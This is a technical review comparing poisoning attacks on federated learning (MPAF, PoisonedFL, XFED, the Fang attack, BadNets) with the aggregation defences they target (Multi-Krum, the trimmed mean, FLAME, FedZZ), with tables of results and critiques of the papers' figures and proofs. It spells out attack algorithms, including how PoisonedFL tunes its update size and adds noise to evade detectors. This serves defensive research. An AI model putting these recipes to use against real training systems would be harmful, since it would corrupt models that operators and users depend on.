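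The attacker adjusts the search to the aggregation rule. For Multi-Krum, it uses the largest factor at which the rule still selects all the malicious updates. Against norm-bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit and then averages, it makes the update exactly as long as the limit. Against plain averaging, it skips the search and multiplies the update by $10^{20}$.

The attacker needs to know the global model, the aggregation rule and, for norm-bounding, the exact limit, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume it knows. It doesn't need other clients' updates, because it can estimate the mean and length of honest updates from the data on its own devices. The paper doesn't measure what happens if the attacker assumes the wrong rule. The harmful direction would stay the same, but the attacker might choose a scaling factor that the real rule rejects.

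Shejwalkar and colleagues describe projected gradient ascent as stronger than the earlier attacks. But with 1% of clients malicious and a server using norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack they tried, including this one, lowered the model's accuracy by more than one point in most settings. The losses of 20 to 80 points in the tables above came from experiments with 20% malicious clients. When only 1% are malicious, most rounds include none of them, and a better attack direction can't make up for that.

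## Model poisoning without knowledge of the server's defence

An attacker who doesn't know the server's defence can still save the global models it receives and compare them from round to round to see how its own updates affect them. The attacks MPAF (2022) and PoisonedFL (2024) use only these models. Neither requires the attacker to break into anyone's phone, because it can register fake clients and run many of them on one computer, using emulators (programs that imitate a phone).

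### Pulling the model towards a bad one

Fake clients hold no real data, so the attacker can't compute an honest update and reverse it. Cao and Gong first tried two simple substitutes. In one, the fake clients send large random vectors. In the other, they send the reverse of the global model's last change, assuming that honest training is still moving the model in the same direction. Both ruined the model under plain averaging. But when the server used the trimmed mean, neither lowered accuracy by more than 4% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes.

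For MPAF, the attacker picks a base model $w'$ that performs badly, such as one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

$$g_t=\lambda(w'-w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number, one million in the main experiments. The vector $w'-w_t$ leads from the current model to the base model.

Under plain averaging, such a large factor doesn't bring the model to $w'$ but sends it far past. Cao and Gong used 1,000 genuine clients and usually 100 fake ones, so the fake clients made up one eleventh of the mean. With the server learning rate of 0.01 that they used for images, the model moves about

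$$0.01\times\frac{10^6}{11}\approx909$$

times the distance to $w'$ in one round. The result is useless anyway, and 1% of fake clients was enough to reduce accuracy to random guessing. Under the trimmed mean, the server removes the extreme values, so their size hardly matters and each parameter just shifts somewhat towards its value in $w'$. This fits the finding that raising $\lambda$ above 1 made almost no difference there.

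With the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%, even though the server was given the number of fake clients and trimmed that many values from each end. Shortening long updates before trimming didn't stop the attack either. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy under attack was 68% with the best length limit, compared with 85% with no attack and no limit. A tighter limit weakens MPAF further but also shortens honest updates, so the model learns less.

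### Attacks that undo their own work

Cao and Gong suspected that their two simpler attacks failed because they pushed the model in different directions in different rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured this effect in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, counting a parameter as flipped if the malicious clients pushed it in opposite directions in consecutive rounds. On handwritten digits with the trimmed mean, more than 35% of the parameters flipped per round under MPAF. Under the Fang attack, which the attacker fits to a known rule, about 10% flipped during the first 1,000 rounds, when the model made many errors. Later the rate rose above 40%, and the model became accurate.

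Suppose a defence lets malicious clients move a parameter by only 0.001 per round. Over 6,000 rounds, pushes in the same direction add up to 6, while pushes in random directions typically add up to only about $0.001\times\sqrt{6000}\approx0.08$. Honest clients would pull the parameter back in both cases, so the real drift would be smaller.

For MPAF, though, flipping is not simply a sign of failure, because the attack reverses its push on a parameter only when the parameter crosses its value in the base model. A parameter that keeps flipping is therefore staying close to where the attacker wanted it. The model still classified about 89% of the digits correctly, so the honest clients had evidently found an accurate model that agreed with the base model in many of its parameters. MPAF's fixed target is thus also a weakness, because the attack stops pushing a parameter once it gets there.

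### How PoisonedFL works

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie and colleagues propose, has no destination. Before the attack starts, the attacker draws a random sign vector $s$, with +1 or −1 for each parameter, and pushes every parameter in that direction for the whole of training. No special direction is needed, because an accurate model becomes nearly useless if it moves far enough in a random one. Every fake client sends

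$$g_t=c_t\,\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert\;v_t\odot s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The vector $v_t$ has length 1 and no negative entries, and it divides the push among the parameters. The factor $c_t$ sets the length of the update relative to the global model's last change. The attacker works out both from the models it has received.

1. It computes the last change, $w_t-w_{t-1}$.
2. It rescales its own previous update to the same length and subtracts it. The remainder is a rough estimate of what the honest clients contributed.
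3. It drops the signs of the remainder and scales the result to length 1, which gives $v_t$.
4. It counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of $s$ over the last 50 rounds. If the number is no higher than chance would explain, the defence has probably been rejecting its updates, and it multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7. Otherwise it leaves $c_t$ alone.

The factor starts at 8 and never falls below 0.5.

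For example, an attacker wants to raise both parameters of a two-parameter model. The last change was $(0.3,-0.4)$, which has length 0.5. The attacker's previous update, rescaled to this length, is $(0.4,0.3)$. Subtracting it from the last change leaves $(-0.1,-0.7)$, so $v_t\approx(0.14,0.99)$. With $c_t=8$, the new update has length 4 and is about $(0.57,3.96)$. The attacker pushes harder on the second parameter, which had just fallen instead of rising.

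The test in step 4 has a low threshold. If the defence blocks everything, about half the parameters will match $s$ by chance. In a model with a million parameters, the standard deviation of that count is 500. At the 1% significance level that Xie and colleagues use, about 501,160 matches, or 50.12%, are therefore enough to count as success. The test can show that some of the attack is getting through, but not that it is doing any harm.

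### Error rates under eight defences

The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The fake clients were one sixth of the total, although Xie and colleagues call this 20% fake clients. The server picked a tenth of all clients per round and trained for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. For two of the five datasets, the table gives the percentage of test examples that the global model misclassified.

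| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 34.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 8.7 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 34.8 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 73.6 |
| Median | 34.5 | 61.0 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 70.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 8.4 | 35.1 | 53.9 |
| Norm-bounding | 35.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 8.3 | 26.0 | 70.7 |
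| FLTrust | 34.8 | 34.0 | 88.8 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 67.3 |
| FLAME | 37.5 | 37.0 | 80.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.1 |
| FLCert | 37.9 | 61.6 | 90.0 | 18.3 | 34.9 | 43.6 |
| FLDetector | 34.5 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 99.4 |

FLCert splits the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, removes them, and trains a new model with the median. It detected none of PoisonedFL's fake clients, because their updates are more consistent than those of honest clients. The error on Purchase was 99.4% with FLDetector, compared with 70.5% with the median alone. FLDetector probably removed some honest clients, which would explain the difference by leaving a larger share of fake ones.

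The other three datasets, two of handwriting and one of clothing, gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones were enough for PoisonedFL to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The Fang attack did more damage than PoisonedFL on Purchase with the trimmed mean, raising the error to 70.0%, but its attacker knew the aggregation rule and every honest update.

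Multi-Krum and FLAME rejected most of the malicious updates on Purchase. Multi-Krum accepted about 32%, or roughly eight of the 24 in a typical round. The server averaged these eight with 112 honest updates, but the error rose from 11% to 74%. FLTrust gave the malicious updates about as much weight as the honest ones.

Adjusting the size of the updates matters only against some defences. When Xie and colleagues used a fixed factor of 100,000 instead, the attack worked about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding, but much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates.

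An attacker can also reconstruct training data from the global models and use it to run one of the older attacks. Xie and colleagues did this with the models from 40 clean rounds. On Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, the Fang attack then raised the error from 15.4% to 25.5%, close to the 28.0% it reached with the genuine clients' updates. PoisonedFL raised it to 85.4%. The reconstruction worked on small, simple images and would probably be harder with more varied data.

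### Defences designed against PoisonedFL

The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* tests three defences that exploit the attack's own regularities.

One defence against PoisonedFL counts how many signs in each client's update change from round to round. The signs in the fake clients' updates never change, so the server can easily separate these clients from honest ones and train a new model without them. The attacker can respond by reversing a random share of the signs and making those entries tiny. On CIFAR-10, once this share exceeded about 8%, the server detected no fake clients and the model did no better than random guessing.

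Another detector looks for clients that send nearly identical updates. It also worked well against the original attack, but failed once each fake client added its own random noise with a magnitude more than about 1.2 times that of the update.

The remaining defence rescales the model's total change since the start of training to a fixed length, rather than acting on individual clients. This lowered the error on Purchase, but the error stayed high because shortening the change doesn't correct its direction.

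Xie and colleagues conclude that these defences are insufficient. But in the two detection tests, the attacker knew something about the defence, because it changed its updates to suit a particular detector. They tested both adapted attacks only with the median, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding. Adding noise 1.2 times as long as the update makes the update about $\sqrt{1+1.2^2}\approx1.56$ times as long, which might lead Multi-Krum to reject it. A server that combined a detector with Multi-Krum could therefore be much harder to beat than either test suggests.

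### A retest with fewer clients and rounds

*XFED* tests both fake-client attacks again and adds one of its own, for compromised clients that never communicate with each other. Each malicious client trains honestly to get $\phi$ and sends

$$\phi-\mu\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

The attack uses past changes in the global model to set the distance $\mu$. For each parameter, it adds the median change to four times the typical deviation from that median. These sums form a vector whose length is $\mu$. The reasoning is that late in training, honest models differ from each other about as much as successive global models do.

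The paper defines $\phi$ as the client's complete new parameters, not their difference from the global model. If the program follows this definition, the attack pulls every parameter towards zero. That direction is nearly the same for all malicious clients and changes little between rounds, which would explain how the clients can reinforce each other without communicating.

The next table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy by on CIFAR-10. The first column comes from the error rates above, and the other three from *XFED*.

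| Defence | PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues | PoisonedFL, retested | MPAF, retested | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 55.5 | 38.2 | 8.9 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.3 | 50.9 | 8.3 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 54.0 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| FLAME | 42.6 | 8.9 | 11.5 | 67.5 |

In the retest, PoisonedFL did almost as well as before against the trimmed mean but nearly failed against Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME. The retest had only 50 clients and 255 rounds, whereas Xie and colleagues trained for 10,000 rounds on CIFAR-10. The small push in each round therefore had far less time to add up in the retest. The attacker may also have had too little time to find an update size that the defence accepts. If it runs its test once every 50 rounds, it can reduce $c_t$ at most five times in 255 rounds, from 8 to about 1.3.

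The retest mostly simulates a group of organisations that all take part in every round. Xie and colleagues designed PoisonedFL for large numbers of phones and concede that it would be harder to get fake clients into a group of verified banks or hospitals. The low figures therefore don't refute their results, but they suggest the attack depends on long training.

### Servers that keep their rule secret

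Zhao and colleagues ask how much a server gains by hiding its aggregation rule. In their model, the server chooses from a set of rules, and each rule has one attack that damages it most. They measure a rule's weakness by a coefficient $\alpha$. The squared distance between the server's result and the honest mean is at most $\alpha$ times the variance of the honest updates, so a lower $\alpha$ is better.

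A server with a static defence uses the same rule in every round. If the attacker knows the rule, it picks the matching attack and does the maximum damage. Even if the rule is secret, the attacker can find the matching attack by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend a dynamic defence, in which the server draws a rule at random in every round.

Zhao and colleagues claim that a secret, changing rule lowers the damage from an attack from the maximum to the expected level. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy by 30 points under rule A and 6 points under rule B. If the server picks each rule half the time, the average loss is 18 points.

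Most of this gain comes from choosing the rule at random rather than from keeping the set of rules secret. *MixTailor: Mixed Gradient Aggregation for Robust Learning Against Tailored Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier defence of this kind, in which the attacker may know the whole set of rules but not which one the server will draw. Suppose a second attack, fitted to rule B, does 4 points of damage under A and 26 under B, or 15 on average. An attacker who knows both rules chooses the first attack, which averages 18. One who doesn't know them might choose either attack with equal probability and do 16.5 points of damage on average. Drawing the rule at random therefore prevents 12 points of damage compared with always using A, and hiding the set prevents another 1.5, though an attacker who happens to choose the first attack still does 18 on average.

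A random choice is not always better than a fixed one. If the server had a rule that lost no more than 10 points under any attack, it should use that rule in every round instead of mixing it with A and B.

Zhao and colleagues also prove how much of the mixture has to withstand an attack. They use the inner product of the server's result with the honest mean, which is positive if the two point roughly the same way. Say that it is at worst −2 under the rules that the attack defeats and at least +1 under the others. The average is certain to be positive if the server picks the others with a probability above

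$$\frac{2}{2+1}=\frac23$$

With four equally likely rules, the server can withstand the defeat of one but not two. A second theorem shows that, within this limit, training settles near a solution, but when clients' data differs, an error proportional to the average $\alpha$ remains no matter how long training lasts.

The experiments used FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 200 clients, 2.5% to 10% of them malicious. The server chose its aggregation rule from the median, the trimmed mean, Bulyan and a version of Krum. Against the Fang attack and the fitted attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, choosing a rule at random from a secret set worked better than using any fixed rule the attacker knew or choosing at random from a known set. The advantage held with up to 1,000 clients. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how the attacker chose its attack when the set was secret, and a poor choice would make secrecy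 look more useful than it is.

The server did better still with a weighted draw, in which it trains on a small clean dataset of its own and favours rules whose results resemble its own update. The improvement comes from having trustworthy data, which would also help a server with published rules.

### Whether secrecy would stop PoisonedFL

The Fang attack requires information about the server's aggregation rule, which the server can keep secret. PoisonedFL works without that information. The attacker only needs to know whether the malicious updates are moving the global model, and can see this whenever the server sends the model out.

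The published tests hardly overlap. Xie and colleagues hid the defence from the attacker, but each of their servers kept the same defence throughout training. Zhao and colleagues tested servers that changed their rule during training, but not against PoisonedFL or MPAF. They included three attacks that do not depend on the server's rule: random noise, label flipping, and a small shift in the average update known as LIE ("a little is enough"). The changing rules did about as well as the fixed ones against these attacks, so secrecy brought no clear benefit.

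Choosing the aggregation rule at random each round can only help if some of the rules withstand the attack. None did in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Xie and colleagues. In the retest, Multi-Krum withstood it, but the median and the trimmed mean failed. The average of the three losses is about 31 points, which is better than the 51 under the trimmed mean but far worse than the 3.5 under Multi-Krum alone. This average is only a rough guide because the losses come from separate training runs. In a mixed run, honest clients could repair some of the damage during the Multi-Krum rounds, but the attack would still push the model in the same direction in all the other rounds.

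A mixture of defences might also mislead the attacker. If enough gets through in the rounds that use the median, the attacker's test passes and $c_t$ stays at 8, even if Multi-Krum rejects every update of that size. PoisonedFL would then never reach the smaller size that gets past Multi-Krum. An attacker who suspected this could start with a smaller factor, but the attack would then be weaker under rules that would have let more through.

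## How well defences hold and how much damage is realistic

Most defences described so far compare the clients' updates on the server. In FedZZ, the defence that Kumar and colleagues tested mainly against M-SimBA, each client checks its own update and tells the server whether to discard it.

### How FedZZ works

Kumar and colleagues assume that training on poisoned data moves a model in a noticeably different direction from honest training. If there were only one attacker, the server could compare each client's update with the average of all the others, in what they call the n-way check. This check needs a separate average for each client, and with two or more attackers, every average includes at least one poisoned update. FedZZ therefore compares each client with a smaller group, called a zone.

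1. The server divides the clients at random into equal zones. With 40 clients, the experiments used two, five or ten.
2. It averages the updates within each zone and sends every client the average of the next zone along. Clients in the last zone get the average of the first.
3. The client trains from the average $a$ it received, which gives new parameters $u$, and computes their cosine similarity, $\frac{u\cdot a}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$.
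4. If the similarity is below 0.97, the client sets a discard flag. It sends the update and the flag to the server.
5. The server averages the unflagged updates into the global model and measures its accuracy on test images.
6. Every five or ten rounds, the server searches for a better division into zones.

Suppose the model has two parameters and a client receives $(3,4)$. If training changes them to $(3.5,3.6)$, the similarity is 0.99 and the server keeps the update. If training changes them to $(4.5,2.5)$, the similarity is 0.91 and the server discards it. A similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. The client starts from the same average that the server later compares its update with, so the check mainly measures how far the client's own data pulled the model away from that average. An honest client with unusual data may therefore fail the check.

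For the search, Kumar and colleagues adapted AFL++, a program that looks for software bugs by making random changes to inputs and keeping the interesting ones. Here the input is a division of the clients into zones. The server alters a division, simulates the result with updates it has already stored, and keeps the division that gives the highest test accuracy. It can't try them all, because 40 clients fit into five zones of eight in about

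$$\frac{40!}{(8!)^5}\approx 8\times10^{24}$$

ways.

### A flag that the client sets

FedZZ depends on the trusted execution environment because the server accepts the flag as true. An attacker who controls the training program could poison the update and report that it passed. The attacker could also multiply every parameter by 1,000, since cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length. FedZZ therefore defends only against data poisoning, and only on devices whose owners can't alter the training program.

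Kumar and colleagues run the check on the client for privacy, so that the server doesn't have to analyse updates that might reveal a client's labels. But the server receives every update anyway, so it could run the check itself and wouldn't need to rely on the client's flags. It probably has to repeat the check during the zone search too, because if the flags stayed fixed, the average of the unflagged updates would be the same for every division and the search would have no basis for choosing one.

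Another weakness of the published algorithm is that flagged updates still enter the zone averages. The server leaves them out of the global model, but clients train only from the zone averages. A poisoned update therefore still reaches the clients of another zone, even if its own client flagged it. Gathering the attackers in one zone wouldn't contain their updates, because that zone's average goes to the next group of clients.

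### Accuracy under M-SimBA

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the experiment with 40 clients and 300 rounds. FL-Defender looks for unusual gradients in the network's last layer.

| Defence | No attack | One malicious client | 30% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 94.62% | 83.77% | 78.36% | 38.26% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.64% | 81.2% | 79.54% | 12.8% |
| FLAME | 94.58% | 85.26% | 78.24% | 30.6% |
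| FL-Defender | 94.73% | 84.15% | 71.28% | 43.36% |
| FedZZ | 94.76% | 88.95% | 85.23% | 67.43% |

FedZZ has the highest accuracy in every column here, although the n-way check did better against a single attacker, with 90.89%. When half the clients were malicious, FedZZ kept 67.43% accuracy, while plain averaging fell to about that of random guessing.

The 50% column is not a fair test of the older rules, because they rely on an honest majority and can't be expected to work without one. Krum's guarantee requires more than 42 clients if 20 are malicious. A trimmed mean that removed 20 values from each end would have none left, so the program must have removed fewer. FedZZ has additional information because it uses the server's labelled test images to choose the zones.

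Kumar and colleagues report accuracy on the same test images used to choose the best of many divisions, which makes the score slightly too high. With 12,000 test images, chance alone typically shifts a measured accuracy by less than half a point, so this can't explain a lead of 24 points. Having the images at all is a bigger advantage, because the zone search wouldn't work without a clean dataset at the server. The paper nonetheless presents FedZZ, unlike FLTrust, as needing none.

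FedZZ's lead is much smaller on EMNIST. With half the clients malicious, it reached 77.74%, against 71.92% for FL-Defender. With 30% malicious, the trimmed mean did better than FedZZ, at 85.38% against 83.61%. The paper claims that FedZZ improves on other defences by at least 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on EMNIST when 40% of clients are malicious, but its table shows FedZZ ahead of the next-best defence by 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on EMNIST.

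Kumar and colleagues claim that FedZZ detects more than 80% of malicious updates, compared with 50% for "existing techniques". Those techniques are random selection of clients and their own n-way check, not Krum, FLAME or FL-Defender. They also report a false positive rate below 45%, but this is the share of discarded updates that came from honest clients, not the share of honest updates that FedZZ discarded.

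### Results that don't fit together

FLTrust reached only 12.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attack and 9.95% at every level of attack, so it was already failing before any client was malicious. Kumar and colleagues suggest that FLTrust suffers when the server's clean data differs from the clients' data, but they don't describe the clean data they used. FLTrust was the best defence against model poisoning in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, so its results here probably reflect a programming error or very unsuitable server data. They don't show how FedZZ compares with a working version of FLTrust.

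FLAME has the same CIFAR-10 results under M-SimBA and static label flipping (DPA-SLF), 85.26% with one attacker and 78.24% with 30% attackers. Each figure is reportedly an average of five runs. Results from two different attacks are unlikely to match to a hundredth of a point twice, so someone probably copied the figures from one table to the other. FLAME's real result under one of the attacks is therefore unknown.

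Krum's result without an attack is also surprising. It slightly outperformed plain averaging, even though it keeps only one client's update per round and the data was moderately non-IID. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and plain averaging 86.6%. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, reached 86.2%. The 40 clients in the FedZZ experiment each had far more data, which helps Krum, but the row may actually contain results for Multi-Krum.

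FedZZ's own results are also inconsistent. The main table gives 85.23% for 30% malicious clients, supposedly with a threshold of 0.97. Another table, which varies the threshold, gives 83.96% for that setting and 85.23% for a threshold of 1.

| Threshold | No attack | 30% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95.05% | 21.03% | 10.24% |
| 0.90 | 95.33% | 69.45% | 42.61% |
| 0.95 | 94.98% | 74.63% | 59.43% |
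| 0.97 | 94.76% | 83.96% | 67.43% |
| 1 | 94.31% | 85.23% | 41.36% |

The main table seems to have taken the figure from the wrong column. With 83.96%, FedZZ would still be ahead of the other defences.

The threshold in the last row is 1, so nearly every client should set its flag, because almost any training changes the direction of the parameters a little. Kumar and colleagues write that this left no updates to aggregate, but a server can't train a model to 94.31% without updates. The program must have done something else in those rounds, such as keeping an earlier model or ignoring the flags, and the paper doesn't describe it.

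The top row is just as odd. FedZZ fell to 21.03%, even though a low threshold lets almost every update through and should make it behave much like plain averaging, which kept 69.26% with 30% malicious clients. The zones themselves may do harm, which flagging would then have to offset. A client in FedZZ starts from the average of a few other clients, so a zone with many attackers can give it a much worse start than the average of all 40 would.

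FedZZ works well only if its threshold is set correctly. At 0.95, its accuracy with 30% malicious clients is 74.63%, below Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME. Kumar and colleagues chose 0.97 because it gave the best results in most of the attacks tested. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect, or whether there is one, can't choose a threshold this way. Accuracy without an attack doesn't help either, because it is nearly the same at all five thresholds.

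### The convergence proof

The paper includes a theorem that the global model's loss never rises from one round to the next and reaches a local minimum in finite time. The proof is by induction, showing that the loss doesn't rise in the first step and that, if it hasn't risen so far, it won't rise in the next.

The proof's argument for the first step is that the loss can't rise because cross-entropy is never negative. But a quantity that is never negative can still rise, for example from 1 to 2. The argument's other premise, that AFL++ produces divisions with a lower loss, is what the proof is supposed to show.

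The later steps repeat the problem. The proof says that because the loss is continuous, there must be a small change to the current division $Z_T$ that doesn't raise it. Continuity means only that a small change in the parameters has a small effect, which could be a rise. A division into zones can't change by an arbitrarily small amount anyway, because each client is either in a zone or not. The formula for the new division is

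$$Z_{T+1}=Z_T+\theta(Z_T-Z^*)$$

where $Z^*$ is the best division and $\theta$ is a small positive number. If we treat the divisions as numbers, with $Z_T=2$, $Z^*=5$ and $\theta=0.1$, the new value is 1.7, which is further from 5. Reversing the sign would correct the direction but not the argument, since nothing shows that a division nearer to the best one has a lower loss.

The proof is therefore circular, because it assumes the improvement it is meant to establish. The algorithm guarantees only that, within one search, the server never replaces a division with one that scored worse on the stored updates. Accuracy can still fall in the next round, when the clients send new updates and the attacker has new poison.

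### The 2022 verdict on production systems

Kumar and colleagues call attacks with more than 30% malicious clients "realistic", and they take their threat model from systems such as Google's keyboard. If a keyboard has a billion installations, even a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, whom Kumar and colleagues cite for that threat model, put the limit far lower, at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

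They then tested how much damage such small shares could do. The table gives the accuracies reported in the paper's introduction for plain averaging with no defence.

| Dataset | Clients | Chosen per round | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

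Data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most two points and model poisoning by up to ten. The paper's results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning. Two of the model-poisoning figures are hard to interpret because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client and 0.01% of 5,000 is half of one. The paper doesn't explain how the simulation handled these fractional clients.

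With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these shares lowered accuracy by more than one point on any dataset. To check whether a slow attack would eventually succeed, Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% model poisoners, ten times their own limit. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with norm-bounding.

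One study concludes that norm-bounding is enough for production systems and takes little computation, because the server only has to measure the length of each update. Multi-Krum, by contrast, compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons if 5,000 clients take part in a round. Even with 10% malicious clients, norm-bounding did about as well as the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 and better on FEMNIST.

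The conclusion is well supported for untargeted attacks on a large system with one of these defences. The evidence is weaker for plain averaging, because the paper's measure of damage can fail to show that the final model is ruined. The paper also does not test targeted attacks.

For cross-silo systems, such as a group of banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning. They argue that model poisoning is impractical because an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally run computer system for a long time, or a member would have to break its contract. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurements, and it may not hold for a loosely organised group.

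In the data-poisoning test, the attackers were customers who gave false data to the banks. The researchers either spread these customers over 50 banks or concentrated them in a few, and neither arrangement had any impact, even with plain averaging. In their example of the concentrated case, all 50 dishonest customers belong to one bank with no other customers, so its data is entirely poisoned, much like that of the single label-flipping client in the FedZZ experiment. Yet that client, one of 40, lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than 12 points. This is another reason to suspect that something in the FedZZ setup made the model unusually sensitive to any bad client.

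### How many clients an attacker could control

Much of the disagreement between the 2022 study and the attack papers comes from how often a malicious client takes part. The table shows the average number of malicious clients per round.

| Experiment | All clients | Malicious clients | Malicious per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Tolpegin and colleagues, 20% | 50 | 10 | 1 |
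| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Fang and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,440 | 240 | 24 |
| Kumar and colleagues, 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Honest clients can repair the damage in rounds without a malicious client. Such rounds make up about 39 in 40 in the first row and about 31% in the experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues, and there are practically none in the remaining rows. The losses of 20 to 80 points in those experiments are therefore compatible with the losses of one or two points in the 2022 study.

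The percentage of clients an attacker controls is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is, because the cost depends on the number of phones. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, controlling 0.01% of a billion clients would cost $2.5 million, while controlling 20% of 1,000 clients would cost $5,000. The attacker also needs people who can break into the app and keep up with its changes, but the cost of hiring them grows little with the number of phones. A limit of 0.01% is plausible for Google's keyboard but less plausible for an app with a few thousand users, and the simulations had only 1,000 to 34,000 clients.

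Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone who controls many phones has better uses for them, such as stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. They also expect that an insider who could corrupt a tenth or more of the clients, for example through the app itself, would probably control the server too. Both points make large attacks for money less likely, but they matter less if the attacker is a competitor or a government that wants the model to fail.

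The estimate assumes that the operator can keep out fake clients. If it can't, the attacker can run emulators instead of buying phones, and the cost of the attack depends on how many each computer can run. PoisonedFL defeated most defences on CIFAR-10 with 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones. At that ratio, an attacker would need 50 million fake clients against a service with a billion users, but only 500 against one with 10,000. For a small service, checking that each client is a real device may matter more than the choice of aggregation rule.

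In a cross-silo system with 40 members, one dishonest member makes up 2.5% of the clients and takes part in every round. The one-attacker column of the FedZZ table is a plausible case for such a system, while the 50% column would require 20 organisations to cheat at once.

### The 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions. It uses two datasets (MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10), IID and non-IID data, and two training methods, for 2,040 settings in all. In the first method, each client takes a single step per round and sends its gradient. In the second, each client trains for longer, as in FedAvg. All clients take part in every round, and the malicious share is apparently 48% with the first method and 20% with the second.

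For model poisoning, the benchmark reports the model's accuracy. Its data-poisoning and hybrid attacks are all targeted, so for these it also reports how often the model makes the error the attacker wanted. The table averages over the attacks in each class, the two ways of training and both kinds of data. The defence DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards those that lie furthest along it.

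| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Norm-bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
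| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. FLTrust came close to this accuracy on MNIST and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR-10, but it used clean server data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which a real operator may not have. Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence on MNIST. Krum's guarantee no longer applied if 24 of 50 clients were malicious.

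Krum and Multi-Krum were nevertheless among the best defences against targeted attacks. Norm-bounding, which takes little computation and did well in 2022, hardly reduced the success of these attacks. A backdoor doesn't need an update with a large norm, so capping the norm doesn't stop it when many clients are planting the same one. Operators worried about both kinds of attack need results for both before choosing a defence.

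Among the model-poisoning attacks, random noise did the most damage on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 50.3% on average, compared with 50.5% for the Fang attack and 65.7% for Min-Max and Min-Sum. Noise isn't necessarily the best attack, because these figures are averaged over defences that include weak ones, such as plain averaging, which crude attacks defeat completely. Min-Max and Min-Sum are designed to get past stricter defences. On MNIST, Min-Sum did more damage than noise.

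BadNets, which plants a visible trigger, was the most successful targeted attack, with success rates of 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. Malicious clients poisoned 20 images in every batch of 64. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 69.7%, so a server that monitored only accuracy would probably miss the attack. Targeted label flipping succeeded much less often, at 26.6% on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10.

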